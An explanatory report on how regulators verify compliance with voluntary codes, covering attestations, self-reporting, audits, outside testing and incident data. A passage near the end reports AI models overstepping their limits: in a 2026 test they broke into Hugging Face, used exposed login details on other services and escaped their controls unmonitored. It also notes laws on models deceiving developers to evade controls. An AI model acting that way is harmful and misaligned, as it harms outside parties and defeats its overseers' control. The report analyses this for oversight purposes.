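The government's largest recent experiment with attestation as a substitute for inspection lasted less than two years. It grew out of a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology then published a framework of secure development practices. In 2022 and 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them to obtain attestations from their vendors. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was responsible for the common form and a central repository of signed copies. The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

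The Biden administration then issued a directive in January 2025 to write the form into federal procurement rules. Vendors would have had to send supporting evidence with their signatures, and CISA would have checked it. The Trump administration retracted that directive before it dropped the signature requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) says many in the industry took the retraction as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

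On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that agencies may still use the form. A vendor may therefore still have to sign one for a particular customer, and a false signature can still lead to prosecution. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored threats from insecure hardware.

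Not everyone in the industry agrees that the form was a burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the software industry group SAFECode, Lipner said that any organisation with a mature security programme would produce the necessary records anyway. His main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the federal framework. Small vendors may see it differently, since the paperwork was presumably harder for them. Vought's word "unproven" is better supported. There seems to be no published comparison of the signed forms with what vendors actually did, so nobody can say whether the signatures were mostly true or whether the scheme made software safer.

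### Companies that report their own violations

Researchers know more about self-reporting under US environmental law, where inspectors visit companies regardless of what they report. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy since 1995 that reduces or waives penalties for companies that find violations through their own checks, report them promptly and fix them. The companies must also commit to regular internal audits. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

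To find out whether these facilities then improved, Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched each one with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections and violations, and the same record of enforcement actions, in each of the two years before the disclosure. The sample had 688 facilities that disclosed and 19,298 that didn't. Toffel and Short followed both groups for up to five years after the disclosure and compared changes in accidental releases of toxic chemicals at the facilities that had to file data on them.

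Facilities that disclosed later had 20% fewer accidental releases than the matched facilities, a drop of about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often. Almost all of the improvement came from facilities with clean records over the previous two years, whose releases fell by 23%. Among facilities with a recent citation, releases fell by 7%, which could easily have been chance. The difference between the two groups is only borderline significant (p = 0.06), so it's too early to conclude that facilities with poor records gain nothing.

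A more serious problem is that facilities count their own accidental releases. Some of the decline could come from less careful counting, especially as inspectors were visiting less often. A facility might also have disclosed a violation because it had just hired a better environmental manager, who would have reduced spills anyway. Toffel and Short partly addressed this second problem by checking that releases at the two groups had followed similar trends before the disclosures. In their 2011 article with the same main title, they concluded that companies that disclosed violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and had earned the lighter inspections.

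Toffel and Short's explanation for why disclosure might be informative is also relevant to AI codes. Joining a code is very easy, so good and bad companies can both do it. Admitting a violation is risky, and a company with a lot to hide has more reason to avoid attention. Some EPA staff did regard disclosures as a warning sign. If the explanation is right, an attestation that lists two failures and the dates the company fixed them is better evidence than one that reports full compliance.

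*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), by the same two researchers, examines when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through. The simple model predicts the effect of surveillance, because surveillance raises p. It doesn't explain why threats would make companies less likely to follow through, but a company that signs mainly to escape punishment may do the minimum.

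All of these facilities had to obey the law whether or not they reported anything. The studies therefore support self-reporting as an addition to inspection. They offer little reassurance about the White House commitments, under which no inspector would visit a company that failed to report.

### True reports that mislead

A penalty for false statements also does little to stop a company from misleading people with true ones. From 1995 the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions, and 417 organisations had taken part by the 2004 reporting year. The law behind the registry required participants to certify that their information was accurate. But according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), they could report their total emissions or "just a single activity" that reduced part of them.

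*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared what electric utilities reported to the registry with what they actually emitted. This was possible because utilities also had to file detailed fuel-use data with a federal regulator, as Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE's voluntary climate registry program* notes. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions fell at utilities that stayed out of the registry. An earlier version of the study found that about 60% of participants had increased their emissions, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*. Kim and Lyon also found that joining made no significant difference to carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of output.

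The reports could have been true. Suppose a utility builds a wind farm that cuts its emissions by 100,000 tonnes a year, and burns enough extra coal elsewhere to add 500,000. It can truthfully report a reduction of 100,000 tonnes in a year when its emissions rose by 400,000. An executive could sign that report without any legal risk, so a stricter penalty for false reports would not change it.

Comparing the two groups doesn't prove that the registry made any company perform worse. Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, and they may have been growing faster. But the finding that companies reported reductions while their emissions rose doesn't depend on that comparison.

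An AI company could attest that it had tested one model for its ability to help make biological weapons, while saying nothing about three other models it released that year. To prevent this, a regulator would have to define the claim to cover every model released that year, so that leaving one out would make the statement false: "Between 1 January and 31 December we released the following models, and we tested each of them before release, except as listed."

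### Does liability make companies say less?

A company that can be fined for a false statement can avoid the fine by making no statement. *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the law gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and that silence is probably safer than even careful comments. The essay offers no evidence that companies have responded this way. California's legislators may have had a similar concern when they exempted good-faith statements late in the bill's passage.

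A penalty for signing a false attestation can make published claims more accurate but leave the regulator with less information, because some companies stop making claims. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies comply with a code. Without a penalty, 80 claim to comply, and 30 of those claims (37.5%) are false. With a penalty, 45 claim to comply, and only three of those claims (about 7%) are false. But eight compliant companies now say nothing because their lawyers see no benefit in signing, and the regulator can't tell them apart from the 47 silent companies that don't comply.

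Some evidence suggests that companies do retreat, as the large platforms did when the EU tied its disinformation code to a binding law, though the code's reporting burden and political pressure may also have played a part. In environmental law, Pfaff and Sanchirico (*Big field, small potatoes*, 2004) argue that companies hesitate to audit themselves for fear that regulators will use the results against them. They compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the disclosed violations were typically minor, more often involving paperwork and less often emissions.

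Part of that pattern arises because the EPA's policy excluded violations that caused serious harm and violations that a company found through monitoring the law already required. The second exclusion would rule out many emissions breaches. Even so, a regulator who judged an industry by the violations it reported would have formed too favourable a view of it.

Legal protection for companies that report problems can reduce their fear, but too much of it seems to backfire. *Allowing companies limited privilege for self reporting emission* (Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, 2013) summarises a study of manufacturers, which found that reducing penalties for companies that audited themselves and reported violations lowered both pollution and inspections. Full immunity generally raised both. A company that faces no penalty for violations it reports has less reason to prevent them.

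*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2004, first written in 1991) showed that a regulator can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence if the penalty for reporting a violation is about the same as the average penalty for staying silent. With a 10% chance of detection and a fine of $4.6 million, staying silent costs $460,000 on average. A company that can settle for $450,000 by reporting should do so, and it still has nearly as much reason as before not to break the rules. The regulator also saves the cost of catching it. But if the chance of detection is only 1%, the penalty for reporting has to fall below $46,000, which would do little to deter a large company, so leniency can't replace detection.

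California limits silence more directly by requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can shorten these documents or make them vaguer, but they can't stop publishing them. For models used only internally, however, the late amendments removed risk assessments from public disclosure, and summaries go confidentially to the state's emergency services office instead. Nobody seems to have measured whether frontier companies have said less since the law took effect. A researcher could count the specific, checkable claims in the reports each company published with its models in 2025 and 2026, though companies also change what they publish for reasons unrelated to the law.

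## How reliable are audits and outside checks?

Audits and outside checks both make it more likely that someone will catch a false report. In an audit, someone other than the people who did the work examines evidence inside the company against stated criteria. In an outside check, someone tests the company's conduct without its cooperation, relying on public information or ordinary use of its product. Auditors can see far more than outside testers, but they are less independent because the company usually picks and pays them.

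### How an audit works

Suppose a code commits companies to a safety review before they launch an AI feature. The auditor first turns this promise into criteria, such as "someone outside the product team signs a written review before any customer can use the feature". The auditor and the company then agree on the audit's scope, meaning the products, countries and dates it covers. A company that skips reviews only for its business products will pass if the scope leaves those products out.

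Next, the auditor gathers evidence. Documents show what the policy is, and interviews show whether staff know about it. Records from the company's systems are usually the best evidence of what happened, because staff can't easily rewrite them. The auditor should take the list of launches from the software that releases features, because the safety team's list would probably omit any launch that bypassed the team.

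If the company launched 120 features, the auditor might pick 30 at random and compare each one's review date with its launch date. If 27 were reviewed before launch, two after and one not at all, the auditor would ask for explanations, perhaps test more launches, and then issue an opinion.

The largest audits of technology companies against public rules take place under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires an annual independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2025) describes reports that set out the scope, the tests and a conclusion for each article of the law. An opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that the auditor must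 recommend specific measures when the opinion is not positive.

Audits also differ in who carries them out. Internal auditors know the company's systems and can examine them all year, but they depend on the company for their jobs. A customer can audit a supplier if the contract allows it, and can threaten to switch suppliers, but it will mostly care about the product it buys. An independent auditor is an outside firm that, in principle, has no other stake in the result.

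Auditors offer two levels of confidence. For limited assurance, they check that the company's account is coherent and plausible, and typically conclude that they noticed nothing to contradict it. For reasonable assurance, they test the company's statements independently and state whether it complied. Tremau's *The DSA audits*, from a company that sells online-safety software, calls reasonable assurance the highest level available, though auditors of a platform with billions of videos can still test only a sample. The EU requires reasonable assurance for the platform audits. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, had recommended limited assurance in the first year, while auditors and platforms worked out what the criteria meant. The recommendation had merit, because an auditor can't be very sure that a company's security is "appropriate" until someone defines the word.

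An audit can also cover a single day or a longer period, like the one-day visit and the year of access logs in the model-weights example. Cloud companies often give their business customers a report called SOC 2, which comes in two types. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular day, so a company could pass a week after switching its controls on. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over several months.

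### When the company pays the auditor

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. The best evidence on how much this matters, and whether a regulator can fix it, comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

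From 1996, Gujarat required its most polluting plants to hire a certified auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

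The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the other half under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
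- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system to repeat the auditors' readings. The old audits were very unreliable. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that makes a plant legal without making it look suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

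Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 84% of readings as compliant, but only about 56% were. The overstatement rate, the share of compliance claims that a later check finds to be wrong, was therefore at least a third (28.8 of 84.5 percentage points). Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, lowering the overstatement rate to roughly 8%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned to. Because these were the same firms, the difference can't be due to better auditors joining the new system and is probably due to the incentives.

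The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, engineers measured emissions at plants in both groups and found that the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70% of its actions against readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

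Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They thought higher pay alone would have done little, since an unsupervised auditor could simply keep the money. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warned that the effect might fade if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

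### From factories to technology companies

Audits of AI companies can easily have the same conflict of interest. The audited company hired the auditor directly in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of. An AI company that pays for an audit of its voluntary commitments can look for a lenient auditor, as a textile plant can, and it can also negotiate the criteria, which the plants could not.

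This remedy is harder to apply to AI codes. A second engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the readings. But if one auditor concludes that a company has a "robust" programme against insider threats, a second might honestly disagree, and a bonus for matching the second opinion would reward the first auditor for guessing it. Repeat checks should work better for commitments whose fulfilment leaves records, such as completing a review before a launch.

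Random assignment also depends on having enough auditors. It was easy in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were at work in the first year. By contrast, most of the major platforms chose one of the Big Four accounting firms for their first audits under the Digital Services Act, according to DSA Observatory. Large firms may be more honest because they have more reputation to lose, though Duflo and colleagues noted that even very concentrated audit markets in the US had not kept reporting reliable without oversight. Because an auditor may need months to understand a large company's systems, Duflo and colleagues also suggested assigning auditors to such companies for several years.

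Finally, the plants faced penalties, and in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. A signatory to a voluntary code with no penalties might respond to an honest but damaging report by leaving the code. Audits under technology codes therefore seem likely to become more truthful when the company doesn't control the auditor's pay, but whether conduct improves depends more on who reads the report and what they can do about it.

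The platform audits give some idea of what technology audits look like when the company chooses the auditor. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed the first audit opinions on platforms' duties to assess and reduce risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Most were positive or positive with comments, and only X received negative ones. Auditors issued four disclaimers, meaning they gave no opinion, for companies that the European Commission was investigating over the same duties. Without repeat checks like those in Gujarat, nobody can tell whether the positive opinions were too generous.

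These auditors did not approve everything, however. KPMG, itself one of the Big Four, found that every report contained remarks. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI Consulting, in the 2026 reports, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites, but the auditor rejected the argument. Pornhub still refused in its latest report, so even a clear negative opinion needs a regulator to act on it.

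### Regulators' sweeps

A regulator can avoid the problem of who pays by checking what the public can see. In a sweep, staff from one or more regulators visit many websites or apps over a few days, act as ordinary customers and fill in the same checklist for each one.

In January 2023, consumer authorities from 25 European countries reported that 148 of the 399 online shops they had checked (37%) used at least one of three manipulative designs, such as fake countdown timers. A year later, privacy authorities checked more than 1,000 websites and apps for deceptive designs and found at least one on 97%. The higher figure doesn't mean that websites became much worse in a year, because the second check covered different faults, including privacy policies that were too long or hard to read, and nearly every site will fail at least one item on a long enough checklist.

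Sweeps suit the parts of AI codes that users can observe, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. They can also cover companies that never signed, which gives the regulator a comparison group that surveys of signatories lack. However, a sweep covers only one point in time, and a company may show different versions of a product to users in different countries.

### Test notices under the EU hate speech code

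The longest-running outside check of a voluntary technology code concerns hate speech. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove whatever was illegal. The Commission then arranged for NGOs to test their compliance. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes this test. An NGO first reports a post as an ordinary user would. If the platform ignores the report, the NGO tries again through a channel reserved for trusted organisations. It records what happens and sends the results to the Commission.

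The first seven rounds used essentially the same method. In the seventh, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices over about six weeks, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Results published | Notified posts removed | Notices reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| June 2017 | 59% | 51% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 82% |
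| February 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 90% |
| October 2021 | 63% | 81% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 61% | More than half |

Only the last column measures compliance with the 24-hour promise. The average share of notices reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90% to 64% between 2020 and 2022, but every platform still complied, because the code required them to review only a majority in that time. The removal rate is harder to interpret because platforms promised to remove illegal posts, and they don't always agree with the NGOs about which posts are illegal. In 2022, Facebook disputed 15.5% of the notices it received and removed 69.1% of the reported posts. If it left up everything it disputed, it removed about 82% of the posts it accepted were illegal.

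Platforms may also be wrong when they disagree with outside checks. According to Euronews (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned decisions to leave up possible hate speech in 58% of YouTube cases and 83% of TikTok cases. People appeal only when they think a platform has made a mistake, so little can be inferred from these figures about platforms' decisions in general.

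A bigger weakness is that the platforms knew roughly when the tests would happen. One participant told Michalon that during the testing period "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" at the companies' European headquarters. A Commission official conceded that companies probably knew but denied that it affected their behaviour. NGOs checked this by running their own tests at other times. In one project, a group of organisations collected data in two official rounds and two of its own. With few exceptions, platforms removed more content within 24 hours during the official rounds.

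The group ran its tests at different times, so other changes may explain some of the gap. Results also vary widely by country. Another NGO project found that platforms assessed 98% of reported posts in Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% in Romania, so a small change in the mix of countries can move an average. Still, several projects pointed in the same direction, and the Commission acknowledged lower removal rates at some companies outside the official period, in a document carried by EUbusiness. In January 2023, NGOs began a continuous test to make the timing less predictable. It found that most platforms fell well short of their commitments, based on 1,700 to 7,200 cases for each.

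The EU brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act in January 2025, and NGOs tested it that November and December. The European Commission warns in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that these results are not comparable with earlier ones. In *Online hate moderation removals hit a plateau*, Electron Libre nevertheless treats the fall in removals since 2022 as a slight decline. Only five of the services under the code received relevant notices, so the exercise did not test the rest.

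Even the basic finding depends on whose records one uses. The Commission concluded that the platforms tested had reviewed most notices within 24 hours. But INACH, the NGO network that coordinated the exercise, reported in its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) that YouTube had responded that quickly to only 20% of the notices that INACH members sent from ordinary accounts, and that 74% showed no sign of assessment. YouTube may have reviewed some notices without replying. INACH also counted fewer notices than the Commission, and all the platforms tested except X classed a significant share of notices as disputed or mistaken, often because the NGO had used the wrong channel. An outside tester can see whether a platform replied, but it takes an auditor to establish whether anyone reviewed the notice.

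Testers can also get better treatment than everyone else. In 2022, platforms' removal rate was 25 percentage points higher for posts reported through trusted channels than for posts reported by ordinary users. According to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, the Slovak organisation digiQ found in 2025 that platforms removed over 85% of illegal content when experts reported it, but that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports from ordinary users. TikTok took half an hour, which would rate very highly under a code that measured only speed, but nearly 80% of the content stayed up.

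### What outsiders can and can't see

Some commitments in AI codes are easy to test from outside, while others leave hardly any public trace.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or model report | Whether it exists, when it appeared and what it covers | Whether it is true |
| Mark AI-made images and audio | Whether the mark is present in a test batch and survives cropping or copying | Output from models that are not open to the public |
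| Make models refuse dangerous requests | How the public model responds to test requests | How versions for staff or selected customers respond |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | What results the company published, and what the model can do after release | When the tests took place and which results the company left out |
| Protect model weights | Almost nothing, unless the weights leak | Access lists, logs and staffing |
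| Hold back a model that is too risky | Whether published results cross the company's own threshold | Unpublished results and models used only inside the company |

Outside tests can also estimate what share of AI-generated content a platform labels, which is more useful than the total number of labels. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform. A researcher could upload 200 AI-generated clips without declaring them and count how many TikTok labelled. If it labelled 120, its detection rate for clips of that kind would be about 60%.

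Outsiders have to rely on leaks, whistleblowers or audits to check the commitments in the bottom half of the table. Verifying these commitments at frontier AI companies would require access that the companies have only begun to offer.

### Objections to audits

Critics say audits cover too little because a company can narrow an audit's scope, much as it can narrow an attestation's. A regulator or the body behind the code could set the scope instead, and every report could list the products and commitments it excludes. This would cost almost nothing, though companies will probably resist it.

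Another complaint is that audits reward paperwork. DSA Observatory found that auditors in the first round checked whether platforms had documented their risk assessments and linked the risks to countermeasures. A platform could pass with a thorough document about the wrong risks. Scott and Jahangir note that the 2026 reports do not address whether users are safe. Auditors can reply that they must apply the criteria they have, and that a company with no records probably isn't managing its risks well either. That is fair, but it is also a reason to improve the criteria and add a separate adequacy review. The FTI Consulting opinion on Pornhub suggests that auditors can judge substance when the duty is clear enough.

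Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. A proper audit in Gujarat cost about $900, but an audit of a large technology company takes a team of specialists months of work. A regulator can limit the total cost by auditing a random fifth of signatories in depth each year, rather than all of them superficially, and every company would still face a one-in-five chance of an audit.

Companies also worry about confidentiality, because an auditor may need to see trade secrets, personal data or security details that would help an attacker. The usual answer is to let the auditor see everything under a duty of secrecy and publish only the opinion and a description of the tests. But the public then has to trust the auditor. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found that even auditors with legal access had significant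 difficulty verifying the companies' transparency practices. A regulator could privately repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests and publish how often the results matched. This would give the public a measure of the auditor's accuracy without revealing any company's secrets.

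## What can incident data say about compliance?

Breaches, accidents and complaints sometimes expose practices that a company would never show an outside tester. Regulators count them partly for that reason, and partly because they reflect a code's aims more directly than paperwork does. If intruders get into a company's systems every month, its security policy probably isn't working, even if it is well written. But the number of reported incidents depends on how hard a company looks for problems and how willing it is to admit them, as well as on how often things go wrong.

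### Why the safer company can look worse

The number of incidents a regulator hears about is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

Suppose Company A has 100 incidents in a year and Company B has 200. Company A monitors its systems well and reports most of what it finds, while Company B does neither.

| | True incidents | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
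|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 90% | 80% | 72 |
| Company B | 200 | 40% | 30% | 24 |
| Company B after a reporting law | 200 | 40% | 90% | 72 |
| Company B with the law and better monitoring | 200 | 80% | 90% | 144 |

Suppose Company A files three times as many incident reports as Company B but has half as many incidents. If a new law then raises the share of detected incidents that Company B reports from 30% to 90%, its count triples. If Company B also doubles its detection rate, its count reaches six times the original. A journalist looking at those figures might conclude that the company's security had become much worse, even though the number of incidents had not changed.

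A regulator that knew both shares could divide 24 by 12% (40% of 30%) to get 200 incidents, but usually it can only guess at the shares. If Company B detects between 30% and 60% of its incidents and reports between 20% and 50% of those, its 24 reports could reflect anywhere from 80 to 400 incidents.

Incident counts also depend on how much work a company's AI agents do. If Company A had 100 incidents in a million hours of work by AI agents and Company B had 200 in ten million, Company A had one incident per 10,000 hours and Company B had one per 50,000.

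### How much goes unreported

The best way to measure under-reporting is to learn about incidents from someone other than the victim. The FBI was able to do this with Hive, a criminal group that locked organisations' files and demanded payment, because from July 2022 it had secret access to the group's network and could see whom Hive attacked. When the FBI announced the operation in January 2023, its director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. Victims nearly always notice this kind of attack, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the last term of the formula. The figure covers one criminal group, and some victims may have told a regulator or an insurer instead of the police.

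Companies may also be more likely to hide the worst attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light. They concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, though some investors may have been reacting to the concealment. The comparison excludes attacks that nobody discovered.

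Making reports compulsory can quickly change the number of reported incidents. Most British organisations had no legal duty to report breaches of personal data until May 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received 3,311 breach reports in the year to March 2018 and 13,840 in the following year. Breaches almost certainly did not quadruple in a year. Some of the rise came from organisations reporting out of caution, since the regulator found that most of the reports it closed needed no action. Counts from before and after a reporting duty begins are therefore not comparable, and a regulator should start a new series from that date.

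### Incidents and breaches of a code

A company can have an incident despite following a code carefully, or avoid one by luck while ignoring the code. Suppose that 60% of companies comply with a security code, and that a serious incident hits 10% of compliant companies and 30% of the others each year. If every incident becomes public, a company that has one has a 33% chance of being compliant, which gives a regulator good reason to investigate. A year without an incident is much weaker evidence, since it only raises the chance of compliance from 60% to 66%.

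The result can reverse if the regulator hears of incidents only from the companies themselves. If the compliant companies have Company A's habits and the others have Company B's, 7.2% of compliant companies report an incident in a given year, compared with 3.6% of the others, and a company that reports one has a 75% chance of being compliant. A regulator that penalised every company that reported an incident would mostly be punishing companies that followed the code.

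### WannaCry and the health service

On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, spread to more than 100 countries and disrupted England's National Health Service. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption but no infection.

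The health department told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP, an old operating system. In March and April 2017 NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts asking trusts to install the update that would have stopped WannaCry on newer machines. Nobody had a formal way of checking whether trusts had followed this advice. NHS Digital offered voluntary inspections, and none of the 88 trusts it had inspected passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. Its review after the attack found that trusts had tended to overestimate their readiness, so a survey of trusts in early 2017 would probably have been reassuring.

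Every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, so in this case an infection was strong evidence that a trust had not done everything asked of it. The evidence was not conclusive, because some scanners ran on Windows XP and only their manufacturers could update them, although trusts could have cut these scanners off from the network.

Escaping infection was weak evidence that a trust had looked after its computers. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions. NHS England, which led the response, thought those regions had suffered more because the attack reached them early in the day. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking any more devices. A trust elsewhere could have had equally neglected computers and escaped infection.

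The inspections' pass-or-fail results couldn't separate the careful trusts from the careless ones either. A year after WannaCry, all 200 trusts assessed had failed, which officials attributed partly to the high standard, according to IT Pro's *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment*. The scores were more informative. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS Trusts Fail Government Cybersecurity Tests* reported an average of 63% across 204 trusts, up from an estimated 50% in 2017, although only one trust had passed.

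Even the number of infections is uncertain, because it came largely from the trusts' own reports. Officials later found 21 more trusts whose systems had tried to contact the web address associated with WannaCry. These trusts may have caught the program after the kill switch had made it harmless, or their security staff may have been investigating it. The number of infected trusts was therefore between 34 and 55, or slightly higher, since a few trusts that reported only disruption did have some infected devices. If all 21 were infected, self-reports identified only about 60% of the infected trusts, even though trusts had good reason to ask for help in a national emergency. Officials did not set up a way to check whether trusts had installed the update until the day of the attack, when they asked the trusts to confirm it by midnight.

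### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and said its own security team had also noticed unusual activity.

The incident revealed weaknesses in a part of the company that customers and outside testers never see. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its public products so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It acknowledged that such tests needed stronger protections and better monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

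By 28 July, the investigation had also led OpenAI to a small number of cases in which models had used exposed login details to get into accounts on other companies' services, some during different tests. Its later technical report described unexpected activity by models in May and an outage they had caused in early July. Most of these cases would probably have stayed private if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion.

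Whether OpenAI broke its own safety framework is a separate question. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Outside experts said in February that the company had released it without the safeguards the framework required against a model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days, so that defence would be harder to make for them. A compliance review would still have to decide whether the requirement covered a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

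If the framework didn't cover the test, the incident is evidence that the framework was inadequate, which may be the more important finding. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An examiner would have to judge the July test against the old version, because the new one hadn't been written when the test took place.

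Other developers' silence is hard to interpret. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls, but that this may also have happened elsewhere. The other companies may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or decided not to disclose them.

### Duties to report AI incidents

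Governments have begun to require reports, so that the last term in the formula depends less on goodwill.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Specified deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; the public gets anonymised totals each year from January 2027 |
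| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, under a definition that opens with the same wording as California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the public gets anonymised totals each year from January 2028 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution | The relevant authorities |

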